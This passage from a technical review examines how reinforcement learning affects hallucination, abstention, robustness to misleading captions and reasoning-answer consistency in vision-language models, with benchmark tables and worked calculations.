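| Ocean-R1-3B | RL | 52.8 | 131 | 45.6 | 20 / 63 | 0.53 |
| R1-OneVision-7B | Cold start, RL | 55.7 | 163 | 44.2 | 80 / 77 | 0.46 |
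| OpenVLThinker-7B | Cold start, RL | 59.2 | 188 | 48.9 | 25 / 25 | 0.54 |
| MM-R1-7B | RL | 60.3 | 140 | 54.0 | none listed / 6 | 0.57 |
| MM-Eureka-7B | RL | 62.0 | 140 | 54.0 | none listed / 15 | 0.55 |
| Ocean-R1-7B | RL | 62.3 | 90 | 51.8 | 20 / 63 | 0.63 |
| ThinkLite-VL-7B | RL | 63.3 | 110 | 50.4 | 62 / 8 | 0.52 |

Among the 7-billion-parameter models, those without a cold start averaged 62.0% on perception, and the two with a cold start averaged 57.5%. But the cold-start models were also about six points worse at reasoning, so they may be weaker overall. At 3 billion parameters, the cold-start model scored between the other two. The table omits the base models, so it can't show how much perception any of these models lost in training.

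Other figures don't show a uniform decline. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, list these scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and three reasoning models of the same size:

| Model | HallusionBench | MMStar |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.0 | 54.9 |
| R1-OneVision | 52.5 | 54.1 |
| VLAA-Thinker | 54.7 | 49.7 |
| Vision-R1 | 49.5 | 61.4 |

Two of the three reasoning models beat the base model on HallusionBench, and one beat it clearly on MMStar. Many of the baseline scores come from other papers and a public leaderboard, so test settings may differ between scores.

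Which model hallucinates more can also depend on the test. Fang and colleagues tested models on AMBER, a set of more than 15,000 yes-or-no questions about objects, attributes and relations. R1-OneVision, which had a cold start, scored 81.5%, and MM-Eureka, which did not, scored 83.3%. Both scored lower than Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The researchers also had the reasoning models describe 300 photographs and used a measure called CHAIR to count the descriptions that mentioned at least one absent object. R1-OneVision did better here, with false objects in 36.7% of its descriptions compared with 44.0% for MM-Eureka. Longer descriptions have more room for false objects, so a difference in length could explain the reversal.

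### What happens when the same model writes more

Comparing different models can't separate the effect of length from the effect of training. Chengzhi Liu and colleagues therefore changed how much a model writes without changing its weights. They used three methods:

- They capped the number of reasoning tokens.
- They stopped the model partway through its reasoning and appended the word "Wait", which made it continue.
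- They steered its hidden states towards those of longer or shorter responses, as in their attention experiment.

As responses grew longer, accuracy generally rose and then fell. Longer reasoning worked better on MathVista, while scores on MMHalBench peaked at short or moderate lengths. Leaving the reasoning empty lowered accuracy on both kinds of task, so a moderate amount of reasoning seems to help perception.

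Because the weights stay the same, differences in training can't explain these curves. But the third method may change more than length. The researchers derived the steering from responses to the test questions, and models tend to write their longest responses to the hardest questions, so the steering might also make the model treat an easy question like a hard one.

RH-AUC summarises such curves in one number. The researchers test a model at $n$ lengths and sort the results by reasoning accuracy. They then rescale reasoning accuracy $R$ and perception accuracy $H$ so that the lowest value of each is 0 and the highest is 1, and calculate the area under the curve:

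$$\text{RH-AUC}=\sum_{i=0}^{n-2}\frac{R_{i+1}-R_i}{2}\,\big(H_{i+1}+H_i\big).$$

Suppose a model scores 40, 45 and 50 on reasoning at three lengths, and 60, 64 and 56 on perception. The rescaled values are 0, 0.5 and 1 for reasoning and 0.5, 1 and 0 for perception. The area is 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 1, or 0.625.

The published scores suggest that each model's results are rescaled separately. LLM-R1-3B has the lowest perception accuracy in the table but the same RH-AUC as R1-OneVision-7B, whose perception accuracy is seven points higher. If the rescaling is separate, a model that did ten points worse on everything at every length would keep its RH-AUC. A model whose perception rises in step with its reasoning would also score 0.5, as would one whose perception falls in step as its reasoning improves. RH-AUC describes the shape of the trade-off, so it is a poor guide to how much a model hallucinates.

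### Visual forgetting

Tian and colleagues also tested the effect of reasoning length with the weights fixed. Their early-decision test stops the model at a comma, a full stop or a line break and asks for an immediate answer. Accuracy rose early in the reasoning and then levelled off. On MMStar and HallusionBench, it ended more than 2% below its peak, which cancelled most of the benefit of reasoning.

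The researchers had GPT-5 classify Vision-R1's wrong answers, of which 55.23% were perception errors and 33.05% were logical errors. They called an error recoverable if the model gave the right answer at at least one earlier stopping point. The paper reports a figure of 32.35% for recoverable perception errors but also says that most perception errors were recoverable. Both statements can be true if 32.35% is a share of all errors, because that would be 59% of the perception errors.

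Counting a question as a success if the model is right at any stopping point inflates the success rate. A model that guessed independently among four options at ten points would be right at least once 94% of the time. Successive answers from the same chain of thought are not independent, so the real inflation is smaller. One could correct for it by also counting the questions that the model answered wrongly at some earlier point but correctly at the end.

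Tian and colleagues attribute the late decline to "visual forgetting". They argue that as the response grows, the model relies more on its own text and less on the image. To test this, they interrupted the reasoning at four points and inserted either the image again (visual replay) or a sentence such as "I have to look back" (the focus prompt). Averaged over four benchmarks, visual replay raised accuracy by about 1.5 points for VLAA-Thinker and 1.4 for Vision-R1, while the focus prompt raised it by about 0.6 for each.

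These gains are better evidence of visual forgetting than a falling attention curve, which can result from dilution alone. But a second copy of the image could also help a model that misread the first copy and forgot nothing. Placing both copies before the reasoning begins would separate the two explanations. The gains are also small, so visual forgetting is probably one of several limits on these models. The experiment doesn't support the researchers' claim that it is the fundamental cause.

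During training with VAPO, a proposed remedy, the model judges at 20 random points in each chain of thought whether a claim about the image is true. Correct judgements add to the reward if the final answer is also right, and later points count for more. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.4 on HallusionBench.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always make responses longer. When *SSL4RL* (2025) trained models on perception tasks, response length changed by less than 50 tokens. In its examples, the trained models depend more on the image and less on language priors. Tian and colleagues cite another study in which visual reasoning became shorter as accuracy improved. In such cases, longer responses can't explain an increase in hallucination.

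### From the chain of thought to the answer

A false statement in the reasoning is harmless to the user unless the final answer repeats it. Fang and colleagues checked how often answers repeat such errors by scoring the reasoning and the answer separately when R1-OneVision and MM-Eureka described photographs. When the reasoning mentioned an absent object, most answers did too, a higher rate than in Qwen2.5-VL's answers. When the reasoning contained no hallucinations, the answer almost never did.

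Working mainly with R1-OneVision, Ma, Suo and colleagues found a correlation above 0.96 between hallucination in the reasoning and hallucination in the answer (*Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, 2026). Both groups conclude that hallucinations spread from the reasoning to the answer.

That is plausible, since the model conditions its answer on what it has already written. But a cluttered photograph can cause errors in both the reasoning and the answer without one causing the other. The task also encourages repetition, since a model that has already described the photograph in its reasoning can answer a request for a detailed description by writing much the same thing again. The correlation could be far lower for questions with short answers, such as the perimeter of the parallelogram.

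A stronger test is to change the reasoning and see how the answer changes. At suspicious reasoning steps, Ma and colleagues made R1-OneVision less likely to pick words that the visual tokens support only diffusely, with no clear source in the image. The CHAIR rate fell by 30%. Fang and colleagues trained another model, Orsta-R1, to prefer corrected chains of thought. With their full method, 35.3% of its descriptions mentioned an absent object, compared with 37.3% when they left out the part that targets the reasoning. On 300 photographs, that is a difference of only six descriptions.

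Hallucinations are concentrated in certain reasoning steps. Ma and colleagues divided the reasoning into "normal" steps and "divergent" ones, in which the model moves by association to things the image may not show. GPT-5 proposed the labels, and three graduate-level annotators checked them. Divergent steps contained about five times as much hallucination as normal ones. Part of this difference may come from the definition, since annotators could call a step divergent because it departs from the image. The result still suggests that hallucination depends less on how many tokens the model generates than on what it does with them. For example, a model has more opportunities to invent an object when it speculates at length about a photograph than when it does a long calculation from correctly read lengths.

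### Cold start, training data or reward?

The models with a cold start did worst in the comparison by Chengzhi Liu and colleagues. The researchers suggest that supervised fine-tuning teaches rigid reasoning paths, which the model then follows even when simply looking at the image would be enough. Their figures also allow another explanation, that the cold start did its damage mostly by teaching the models to write more. On perception questions, the two cold-start models with 7 billion parameters averaged 163 and 188 tokens, compared with 90 to 140 for the others.

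Comparing checkpoints from before and after each stage better separates the effects of the cold start from those of reinforcement learning. In the geometry tests by Chung and colleagues, R1-OneVision and Vision-R1 lost accuracy on diagrams during their cold starts and regained some or all of it during reinforcement learning. If hallucination also worsened during the cold start and improved during reinforcement learning, the cold start would be the cause. However, these scores measure accuracy on geometry problems, so they are only indirect evidence about hallucination.

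*GRPO-CARE* (2025) similarly reports that a model trained by supervised fine-tuning was more prone to perceptual hallucination than one trained with GRPO. In one case, the fine-tuned model described a ball being hit from a tee, which never happened. The paper concludes that GRPO mainly improves perception. However, it compares two trained models, so the GRPO model could hallucinate less than the fine-tuned one and still hallucinate more than it did before training.

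The RH-Bench table gives little support to the idea that models hallucinate more when they train on a narrow domain such as mathematics, where they have little need to describe photographs. MM-R1 and MM-Eureka list only mathematical reasoning data, 6,000 and 15,000 examples, yet they scored 60.3% and 62.0% on perception. ThinkLite-VL, with 62,000 perception examples, scored 63.3%. With 500 questions, a score near 60% varies by about two points by chance. Chengzhi Liu and colleagues describe their findings about training data as observational because they did not retrain any models.

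A narrow domain may do more harm when training is long. Ye and colleagues trained models for 400 steps on Geometry3K alone, with no cold start, and the models ended up worse at finding a named point than before training. There was no matching run on broader data, so the narrow data, the long training or both could have caused the decline. Misreading a plot is also a different error from describing an absent object.

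The outcome reward is the hardest cause to isolate, because nearly every recipe uses it. An ablation by Tian and colleagues comes close by varying only how many claims about the image VAPO checks, down to zero, which leaves ordinary GRPO. Average accuracy over ten benchmarks was lowest with zero claims and rose quickly as they added more. Rewarding only correct answers therefore misses some achievable improvement, but that doesn't mean it makes a model's perception worse than it was before training.

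*Ground What You See* (Pan, Gan and colleagues, 2026) proposes three ways reinforcement learning could cause hallucination. An inaccurate description early in the reasoning can mislead every later step. Training on one question can change the model's answers to an unrelated question if the two produce similar gradients. Training can also narrow the range of responses the model tries, which makes it overconfident.

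The last mechanism follows from how an update changes word probabilities. Suppose the model samples token $y$ in a response with advantage $A$. Apart from a common factor, the update changes the score $z$ of each token in the vocabulary by

$$\Delta z_y\propto A\,(1-\pi_y),\qquad \Delta z_v\propto -A\,\pi_v\quad\text{for every other token }v,$$

where $\pi$ is a token's current probability. Pan and colleagues argue that positive advantages make the distribution sharper and negative ones make it flatter. This is true when the model samples its favourite token, but not in general. Take three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and suppose a response containing the third receives an advantage of −0.5. The scores change by +0.35, +0.10 and −0.45, so the favourite extends its lead. Punishing a rare wrong word can thus also make a model more certain of its usual one, whether or not the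 image supports it. The formula gives the direction of a single update but not the size of the effect over a whole training run.

### Saying that the image does not settle the question

A reward based only on the final answer gives credit for lucky guesses but not for declining to answer. Suppose that, in a group of five rollouts on the same question, one declines and the other four guess at random among four options. The probability that at least one guess is right is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. When that happens, the rollout that declined falls below the group's average reward, and training makes declining less likely. When every guess is wrong, all five rollouts get the same reward and nothing changes. Discouraging refusals is reasonable on questions that have an answer, but the habit of always answering may carry over to questions that don't.

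Reinforcement learning has made text-only models hallucinate more, in the sense of inventing answers rather than misdescribing images. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) trained four language models on competition mathematics using PPO, an older relative of GRPO. It tested them on questions with no answer, for instance because a necessary number was missing, and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. After training, refusals dropped sharply in all four models, in some cases by more than 80%.

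The researchers then replaced 10% of the training questions with unanswerable versions, for which they rewarded only refusals. Each table cell shows the result of ordinary training first, then that of training with the mixed data.

| Model | Refusals on unanswerable mathematics | Refusals on unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 70% → 70% |
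| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 72% → 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 43% → 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 70% → 70% |

This comparison keeps the model and the algorithm fixed. It shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have to suppress refusals, as long as training includes questions on which refusing is correct. The smallest model hardly learned to refuse on mathematics. Accuracy also fell on some solvable problems, by 3 to 10 points on a set of 40 competition questions.

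Ordinary training can also make models overconfident without changing how often they refuse. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), GRPO training of the text-only Qwen3-8B raised a measure of overconfidence from 0.312 to 0.362. *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (Cui, Yang and Zhu, 2026) reports that vision-language models are poorly calibrated after reinforcement learning and stay confident in wrong answers even when the image is corrupted or ambiguous. The paper notes that a reward for correctness penalises a confident mistake no more than a hesitant one.

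Most evidence on abstention with images comes from comparing prompts, effort settings or released models. *Look Light, Think Heavy* removed critical information from the images in MathVista. Reasoning models then wrote more reflections on both the image and their own reasoning, but still rarely abstained. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave models robot instructions that were ambiguous or impossible in the given scene. Models in the GPT 5.4 family abstained less often at higher reasoning effort. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) found that prompting models to think made abstention less reliable in those with 8 to 32 billion parameters and slightly more reliable in one with 2 billion.

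*TRAPSBench* (2026) found that reasoning made some model families more restrained and others less. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL expressed the most doubt but was the least likely to abstain after expressing it. All sixteen models noticed impossible questions, such as one about the weight of a colour, more readily than gaps in the visual evidence, typically by a factor of about four. The text-only results may therefore understate the problem for images, where models are worse at noticing that something is missing.

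None of these comparisons tests one vision-language model before and after RLVR on questions that the image doesn't settle. The closest text-only parallel, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), also compares pairs of released models, and found a larger gap between answering and abstaining in reasoning models than in their instruction-tuned counterparts. The argument that RLVR makes vision-language models less likely to decline to answer therefore rests on the reward arithmetic, this text-only result and the calibration results. *SAVOR* (2026) addresses the problem by adding a reward for answering "I am not sure" to GRPO.

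A refusal rate can also change for reasons unrelated to the image. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B questions that the images did not give enough evidence to answer. Telling the model to refuse when the evidence was insufficient raised its refusal rate by 30 percentage points when the instruction came before the question and by 45 when it came after. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training also raised the rate, but some responses combined a refusal with an attempted answer. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, models fine-tuned to abstain scored well, but shuffling or removing the images barely changed their performance because they had learned which wordings usually go with a refusal.

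## What happens when the text is misleading or the reasoning is wrong?

A false caption can make a model give a wrong answer about something it can see, and so can a false statement at the start of its chain of thought. When Zhao and colleagues followed models through reinforcement learning training, accuracy on questions with false text rose, but the models' reasoning became less consistent with their final answers.

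### One false caption, from image to answer

Zhao and colleagues give an example from CV-Bench, a benchmark about counting and spatial relations. In a photograph, a red box marks some books and a blue box marks some shelves, and the question asks which is closer to the camera. The right answer is the books, but the researchers preceded the question with a caption that puts the books in the background and the shelves in the foreground.

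They gave this to ViGoRL-Spatial, a model trained with reinforcement learning to tie its reasoning to points in the image. The model wrote that the shelves take up more of the foreground, gave coordinates for them and answered "shelves". When the researchers added that the caption could be wrong, the model answered "books", although it still concluded in its reasoning that the shelves were closer.

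Disclaimers also raised accuracy across models and benchmarks, which is good evidence that the models often had the visual information they needed. One reversal alone could be luck, since there were only two options. Blanking the image or deleting conditions from the text removes information that no disclaimer could restore.

### How much accuracy falls

On five benchmarks of mostly spatial questions, false captions and false opening thoughts both substantially lowered the accuracy of five open models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-VL-7B: SpaceR, Video-R1, Vision-R1, VLAA-Thinker and ViGoRL-Spatial. The neutral caption "This is an image" changed accuracy little, and correct captions raised it, so the drops come from the content of the text.

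Disclaimers also reduced the benefit of correct captions. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models can't judge when to trust text. But a model isn't told in advance which captions are correct, so giving less weight to any caption with a disclaimer is sensible.

Having to commit to an answer explains little of the damage from misleading text. Given "I'm not sure" as an option, the five models chose it for an average of 5.0% of ordinary questions, 6.1% of questions with a false caption and 4.0% of questions with a false opening thought.

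Four commercial models, o3, o4-mini, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3.1-Pro, lost less accuracy. One of Gemini-2.5-Pro's mistakes shows that a model can read an image correctly and still follow misleading text. The image showed four bananas, and the prompt began by stating that there were none. The model counted four in its reasoning, treated the statement as the premise of a puzzle, and answered zero.

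Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gap between open and commercial models reflects a shortcoming of current reinforcement learning methods. But the commercial models may also differ in size, data and every other part of their training. The false-thought test also differed, because the researchers couldn't write the start of the commercial models' reasoning and instead instructed these models to begin with the false statement.

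### Are the trained models worse than the original?

A further test gives exact figures for the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B and four of its descendants. The models had to draw a box around a described object in 9,602 cases, while the added text mentioned an object on the opposite side of the image from the target. The researchers measured the overlap between the predicted and correct boxes as their shared area divided by the total area they cover.

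| Model | Boxes with at least 50% overlap, no added text | Overlap lost with misleading caption | Boxes that moved the suggested way | Overlap lost with misleading thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.4% | 6% | 34% | not tested |
| VLAA-Thinker | 86.1% | 6% | 31% | 22% |
| Vision-R1 | 62.4% | 13% | 32% | 11% |
| SpaceR | 75.6% | 39% | 57% | 80% |
| Video-R1 | 49.7% | 52% | 70% | 19% |

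Three of the four descendants lost more than the original model when given a misleading caption. Their training also included supervised fine-tuning, so the table doesn't establish that reinforcement learning caused the larger losses. Further training can also reduce the loss. SenseNova-SI, a spatial reasoning model built on InternVL3-8B, lost 2%, compared with 20% for InternVL3-8B.

The captions in this test were closer to hints than to false statements, because "This image features an object on the left side of the image" is true of almost any photograph. When given a misleading thought, SpaceR lost 80% of its overlap, but only 45% of its boxes moved in the suggested direction, so following the hint doesn't explain all of the loss. The inserted text probably disrupted its output in some other way too.

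### Confidently wrong

Zhao and colleagues also measured how the models spread probability over the answer letters. If $p_k$ is the probability of letter $k$, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k.$$

Entropy is low whenever one letter has nearly all the probability, even if that letter is wrong, so the researchers also recorded the probability of the correct letter. In VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1, a false opening thought pushed that probability close to zero while entropy changed only moderately, which means these models had become confident in a wrong answer. Adding "but I think" after the false statement restored much of the lost probability.

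The probability that a model gives the correct letter before any false text appears partly predicts whether it will resist that text. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the prediction scored 0.945 for false opening thoughts in SpaceR but only 0.611 in VLAA-Thinker. For false captions, it scored between 0.635 and 0.732 in all five models. The paper suggests using confidence to filter out errors, but the probability used here can't be measured without knowing the correct answer. Entropy can be, but it predicted resistance to false captions less well, with scores from 0.487 to 0.710.

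### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

The consistency judge, the language model Qwen3-32B, assesses whether the reasoning's last conclusion matches the final answer, not whether that answer is right. A response that changes course during the reasoning can still count as consistent.

Human annotators checked 600 of the judge's decisions, with three people reading each response. The judge agreed with the majority in 91.8% of cases. It labelled 208 responses inconsistent, including 41 that the annotators considered consistent, and missed eight that they considered inconsistent. It therefore somewhat overstates the rate of inconsistency, which was 34.7% by its labels and 29.2% by the annotators'.

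Models look less robust when their answers must be consistent with their reasoning as well as correct, because some reason towards a wrong answer and then give the right one. In one example, the researchers started SpaceR's reasoning with the false claim that some yellow apples were at the top of the image. The model concluded that they were at the top, then correctly answered "bottom right". With false captions, roughly 10 to 15% of all responses were correct but inconsistent, and false opening thoughts produced more inconsistency. The models that best kept their accuracy were also the most inconsistent, even on ordinary questions.

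These answers seem to depend only loosely on the written reasoning. On four of the five benchmarks, making a model answer immediately always changed its accuracy by less than 2.5 points. A correct answer that is inconsistent with its reasoning is better than a consistent wrong one for someone who needs only the answer, but worse for someone who reads the reasoning to check the answer.

Even when a model's reasoning and answer agree, the reasoning may not have produced the answer, and either may misdescribe the image. In ViGoRL-Spatial's first response about the shelves, the reasoning matched the answer, but the answer was wrong. Most wrong answers to questions with false captions also matched the reasoning given for them.

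### What changes during training

Zhao and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on three sets of questions. The first had 32,000 spatial and 15,000 counting questions, and the second added Geometry3K. In the third, 40% of the spatial and counting questions also came with extra text, split equally among correct captions, false captions, correct opening thoughts and false opening thoughts. Including correct text kept the model from learning to reject every caption.

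During training, accuracy rose steadily on ordinary questions and on questions with false captions or false opening thoughts, even though the paper's abstract says that reinforcement learning can erode robustness. Models trained without the extra text still did much worse with a false caption than without one. Consistency generally fell, even on ordinary questions.

Training with the extra text raised the model's accuracy on questions with false captions almost to its level on ordinary questions. The model often wrote its own description of the scene before answering, which helped it ignore the caption. It improved less when given false opening thoughts, perhaps because a model tends to continue reasoning that it appears to have started. Consistency still fell relative to accuracy.

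Results varied widely between random seeds, sometimes more than between training sets, so the differences between the three sets are uncertain. The decline in consistency is better supported because it appeared with all three.

### Rewarding consistency

An answer-only reward doesn't directly penalize reasoning that contradicts the answer. Suppose two of five rollouts are correct, but the reasoning in one of them points to a different option. Both correct rollouts receive an advantage of +1.22. If the reward also requires consistency, only one rollout succeeds. Its advantage is +2, and the inconsistent one gets −0.5, the same as a wrong answer.

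Zhao and colleagues trained models with this reward, using Qwen3 to judge consistency. The reward kept reasoning and answers aligned, and it generally raised the share of ordinary questions with a correct and consistent response. But the trained models relied too much on misleading text. *Supplementary Material for On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* plots CV-Bench scores for this reward and for answer-only training. The scores are roughly 0.75 to 0.85 on ordinary questions and 0.5 to 0.7 with false captions.

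Combining the consistency reward with the extra text made training unstable. One model trained this way received an image of carrot sticks between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates, with a caption that called the carrots celery. It copied the caption and answered "celery sticks". A model trained with the extra text but no consistency reward gave its own description of the food and answered correctly. In another case, the model trained with both answered "right" to a yes-or-no question.

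The researchers suggest that copying a correct caption is an easy way to be correct and consistent. That can explain why a model starts copying, but not why copying would be the best strategy. Correct and false additions were equally common, so copying would earn the reward on half of these questions. A model that read the image correctly and reasoned consistently 80% of the time would earn more. The model seems to have settled into copying, which is easier, before it learned the better strategy.

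Training can reward consistency between the reasoning and the answer without reducing accuracy. *GRPO-CARE* gives correct responses a bonus when the reasoning supports the answer, according to a slowly updated reference model. It reports a 6.7% gain over standard GRPO on the hardest level of a video benchmark and a 24.5% increase in consistency. These results don't establish that the model would resist a false caption.

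### False text about strange images

*Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) studies what it calls contextual sycophancy, in which outside text overrides what an image shows. The study used 499 images of strange scenes and 499 ordinary photographs. In one strange scene, someone sweetens coffee with salt. Given false text describing sugar in coffee, GPT-5.1 answered "sugar" when asked about the sweetener.

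The researchers compared this with a procedure in two steps:

1. The model receives the image and the question, without the false text, and writes an account of what it sees.
2. In a separate call, the model receives that account, the question and the false text, with instructions for resolving conflicts, and gives the final answer.

The table shows accuracy in percent on the strange images.

| Model | Image only | Image and false text together | Separate account alone | Both steps |
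|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3 | 7.9 | 49.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3 | 66.7 | 54.9 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 35.7 | 41.7 | 35.9 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | 52.3 | 39.7 | 79.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1 | 49.3 | 32.5 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 56.2 | 77.8 | 48.3 | 68.0 |

GPT-5.1's recovery from 7.9% to 84.2% does not prove that the model perceived the scenes correctly until the text misled it. It scored only 26.3% with no false text, and the other five models did better with the false text than without it.

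The wording of the questions probably explains much of this. Many ask what is usual, such as what food people usually heat in a microwave, but only what the strange image shows (ice cream) counts as correct. A model that answers "leftovers" may have seen the ice cream and answered the question literally. Unlike the image-only prompt, the prompt with false text told models to prioritise the image in a conflict. The second step of the full procedure went further, telling them to answer about this particular image instead of what is typical.

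Withholding the text explains only part of the recovery. When the first step could also see the false text, GPT-5.1 still reached 63.7%. A different two-step version, with the instruction to "use your best judgment" in a conflict, reached only 11.8%, so the instructions matter a great deal.

The source of the false text matters too. The original false text came from Gemini 3 Flash. When GPT-4o wrote new false text for 100 strange images, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% on them with image and text together and 85.0% with both steps.

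False text lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy on the ordinary photographs from 64.0% to 39.1%. This is cleaner evidence that text can override an image, because the usual answer for these photographs is also the correct one.

Lai and Huang tested finished models, so their results can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. They suggest that post-training may teach some models to treat supplied text as an authority, citing the contrast between the two Qwen3-VL models from the same base family. True descriptions of the strange scenes lowered the Thinking model's accuracy by 13.6 points and raised the Instruct model's by 3.9. But the two models may differ in several parts of their post-training, and the researchers present the idea only as a hypothesis.

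### When is it reasonable to trust a caption?

Outside such tests, supplied text is often right, and it can be more reliable than a model's own reading of the image. Suppose a question has two options, the model reads the image correctly with probability $v$, and the caption is correct with probability $c$, independently. When they disagree, exactly one is right, and the probability that it is the model's reading is

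$$\frac{v(1-c)}{v(1-c)+(1-v)c}.$$

Suppose the model is right 80% of the time and captions are right 95% of the time, with independent errors. When exactly one of them is right, the probability that it is the model is 0.04 / 0.23, or 17%, so the model should follow the caption. If captions are right only half the time, as with the extra text in the training runs, that probability rises to 80% and the model should rely on its own reading. A test in which every caption is false penalises any reliance on captions, even when it would be justified elsewhere.

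The balance also depends on the image and the question. A caption deserves more weight when the photograph is blurred or the question is about something the image can't show, such as the date, and little weight when the question is how many bananas are in plain view. Lai and Huang caution against always favoring the image, because images can be ambiguous or deceptive. They suggest that a deployed system might instead point out the conflict, ask for clarification or decline to answer. A multiple-choice test that scores only the chosen option gives a model that reports four bananas no credit for also saying that the caption is wrong.

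## What kind of training makes a model learn from the image?

A model learns from images when it can earn the reward with them but almost never without them. Ye and colleagues showed this by changing only the training questions. Other researchers keep ordinary questions and change the objective to favour using the image. Their methods often raise benchmark scores by a few points, but a model can satisfy most of the terms these methods add to the objective without getting any better at seeing.

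### A task that requires the image

Ye and colleagues wanted training questions that a model could almost never answer from the text alone but could sometimes answer with the image, so that GRPO had correct answers to reinforce. They call this combination visual resolvability.

The training prompts came from coordinate plots like the K8 scene. A program generated 720 scenes with 8 or 12 labelled points, and each scene had two versions that differed in one fact. Each version came with two questions, for a total of 720 × 2 × 2 = 2,880 prompts. The discovery question describes a point and asks for a coordinate, and the identification question asks for the label of the described point. Scenes with 20 points were used only for testing.

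Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model answered every prompt multiple times, both with and without the image. Without the image, 133 of its 46,080 responses (0.3%) were correct. On 92.9% of the prompts, the model was correct more often with the image than without it, but some of its answers with the image were still wrong.

Training used ordinary GRPO, with rewards only for correct answers and format. The two versions of a scene formed separate groups, so solving both earned no bonus. The vision encoder stayed frozen.

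Discovery accuracy on new 20-point scenes rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 steps and 87.5% after 100. Three more runs with different random seeds reached 73.0% to 76.0% after 30 steps. By contrast, after 100 steps of training on Geometry3K, the same model had scored 46.0% on a similar set of 20-point scenes, one percentage point below its starting score.

The model got better at working out which point the question meant and at reading coordinates. The untrained model named the wrong point for 35 of the 200 test questions. On those 35, discovery accuracy rose from 14% to 63% in 30 steps.

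The reward was a poor guide to when to stop training. It passed 0.97 by step 13, but accuracy on the held-out 12- and 20-point scenes kept rising until step 75.

### Did the images cause the improvement?

The trained model answered none of the 200 questions correctly when tested with gray canvases instead of images, so it was using the images. To find out whether it had also learned from them, Ye and colleagues trained other copies on gray canvases (blind training) for 30 steps and tested them with real images. Over four seeds, discovery accuracy fell by an average of 3.3 points after blind training and rose by 32.1 points after normal training. On Geometry3K, blind training had recovered 78% of the gain from normal training in a model of this size.

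This control removes the visual information, but it also leaves the models with almost no correct answers to learn from. At step 30, the blind-trained models were right in at most about 5% of their rollouts. Questions that were simply too hard would have produced the same result.

A second control kept both the images and the reward but added a caption of each image to the training prompt. A larger model wrote the captions without seeing the questions. From the captions alone, the untrained model could answer 58.0% of questions about 8-point scenes and 44.5% of those about 12-point scenes, the sizes used in training. When trained with both image and caption, the model was right in 97% to 99% of its rollouts by step 30, about as often as in normal training. When tested with the image alone, though, it had gained only 12.0 points on 20-point scenes, nearly two thirds less than the 32.3 points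 the same seeds gained without captions.

This is the best evidence that what a model needs to earn the reward affects what it learns, because the images, questions and reward were the same in both conditions. One objection is that the caption-trained models had been trained with a different prompt. Giving them captions at test raised their accuracy to between 61.0% and 65.5%, still below every normally trained model. But poor captions may have limited their accuracy, because captions of 20-point scenes are enough to answer only 13.0% of the questions.

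Training on the discovery question turned out not to be essential. Ye and colleagues replaced it with a question that names the point, and kept the identification questions. The resulting models scored 69.5% to 72.0% on discovery, an average of 4.2 points below models trained on it, but that difference could be due to chance. The models trained without it could combine finding a named point with naming a described one. In the earlier experiment with shapes and grids, separately trained visual skills combined poorly, perhaps because the individual skills were weaker.

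### How far the skill carries over

The model also improved on a find-and-bind test that the researchers had built before the training set. The share of pairs it solved rose from 76.8% to 93.0% after 30 steps, while blind training added 0.2 points.

Gains were smaller on other kinds of image. After 100 steps, two runs had improved by 3.3 and 5.3 points at reading marked values from plots drawn differently. Accuracy on table lookup barely changed, but it had started at 99.3%. Training did not cover which point is nearest to another. On questions about this relation, the model went from solving 19 of 80 pairs to 33 when the plot had five points, and from 22 to 28 when it had 20. This test had no blind-trained control.

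These results show that the model learned to find and read points in coordinate plots, but they don't show that it got better at reading photographs or geometry diagrams. Generating questions with a program doesn't guarantee success. When Ye and colleagues trained on a second constructed set with three question templates, cued readout improved by 15 to 23 points but find-and-bind did not.

### The cost to ordinary questions

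A model trained only on constructed scenes gets worse at other tasks. Ye and colleagues mixed the scenes with ordinary questions from ViRL39K in different proportions and trained once on each mixture, for 30 steps of 240 prompts each. The table shows accuracy in percent, with a dash where the study reports no score.

| Constructed share of training | Discovery, 20 points | Find-and-bind pairs | ViRL39K | MathVista | BLINK |
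|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 47.0 | 76.8 | 50.9 | 68.2 | 53.6 |
| None | 46.0 | 79.7 | 54.8 | – | – |
| One third | 74.5 | 90.8 | 51.9 | 69.6 | 54.7 |
| Two thirds | 74.0 | 92.7 | 52.2 | – | – |
| All | 80.0 | 93.0 | 41.9 | 53.2 | 45.7 |

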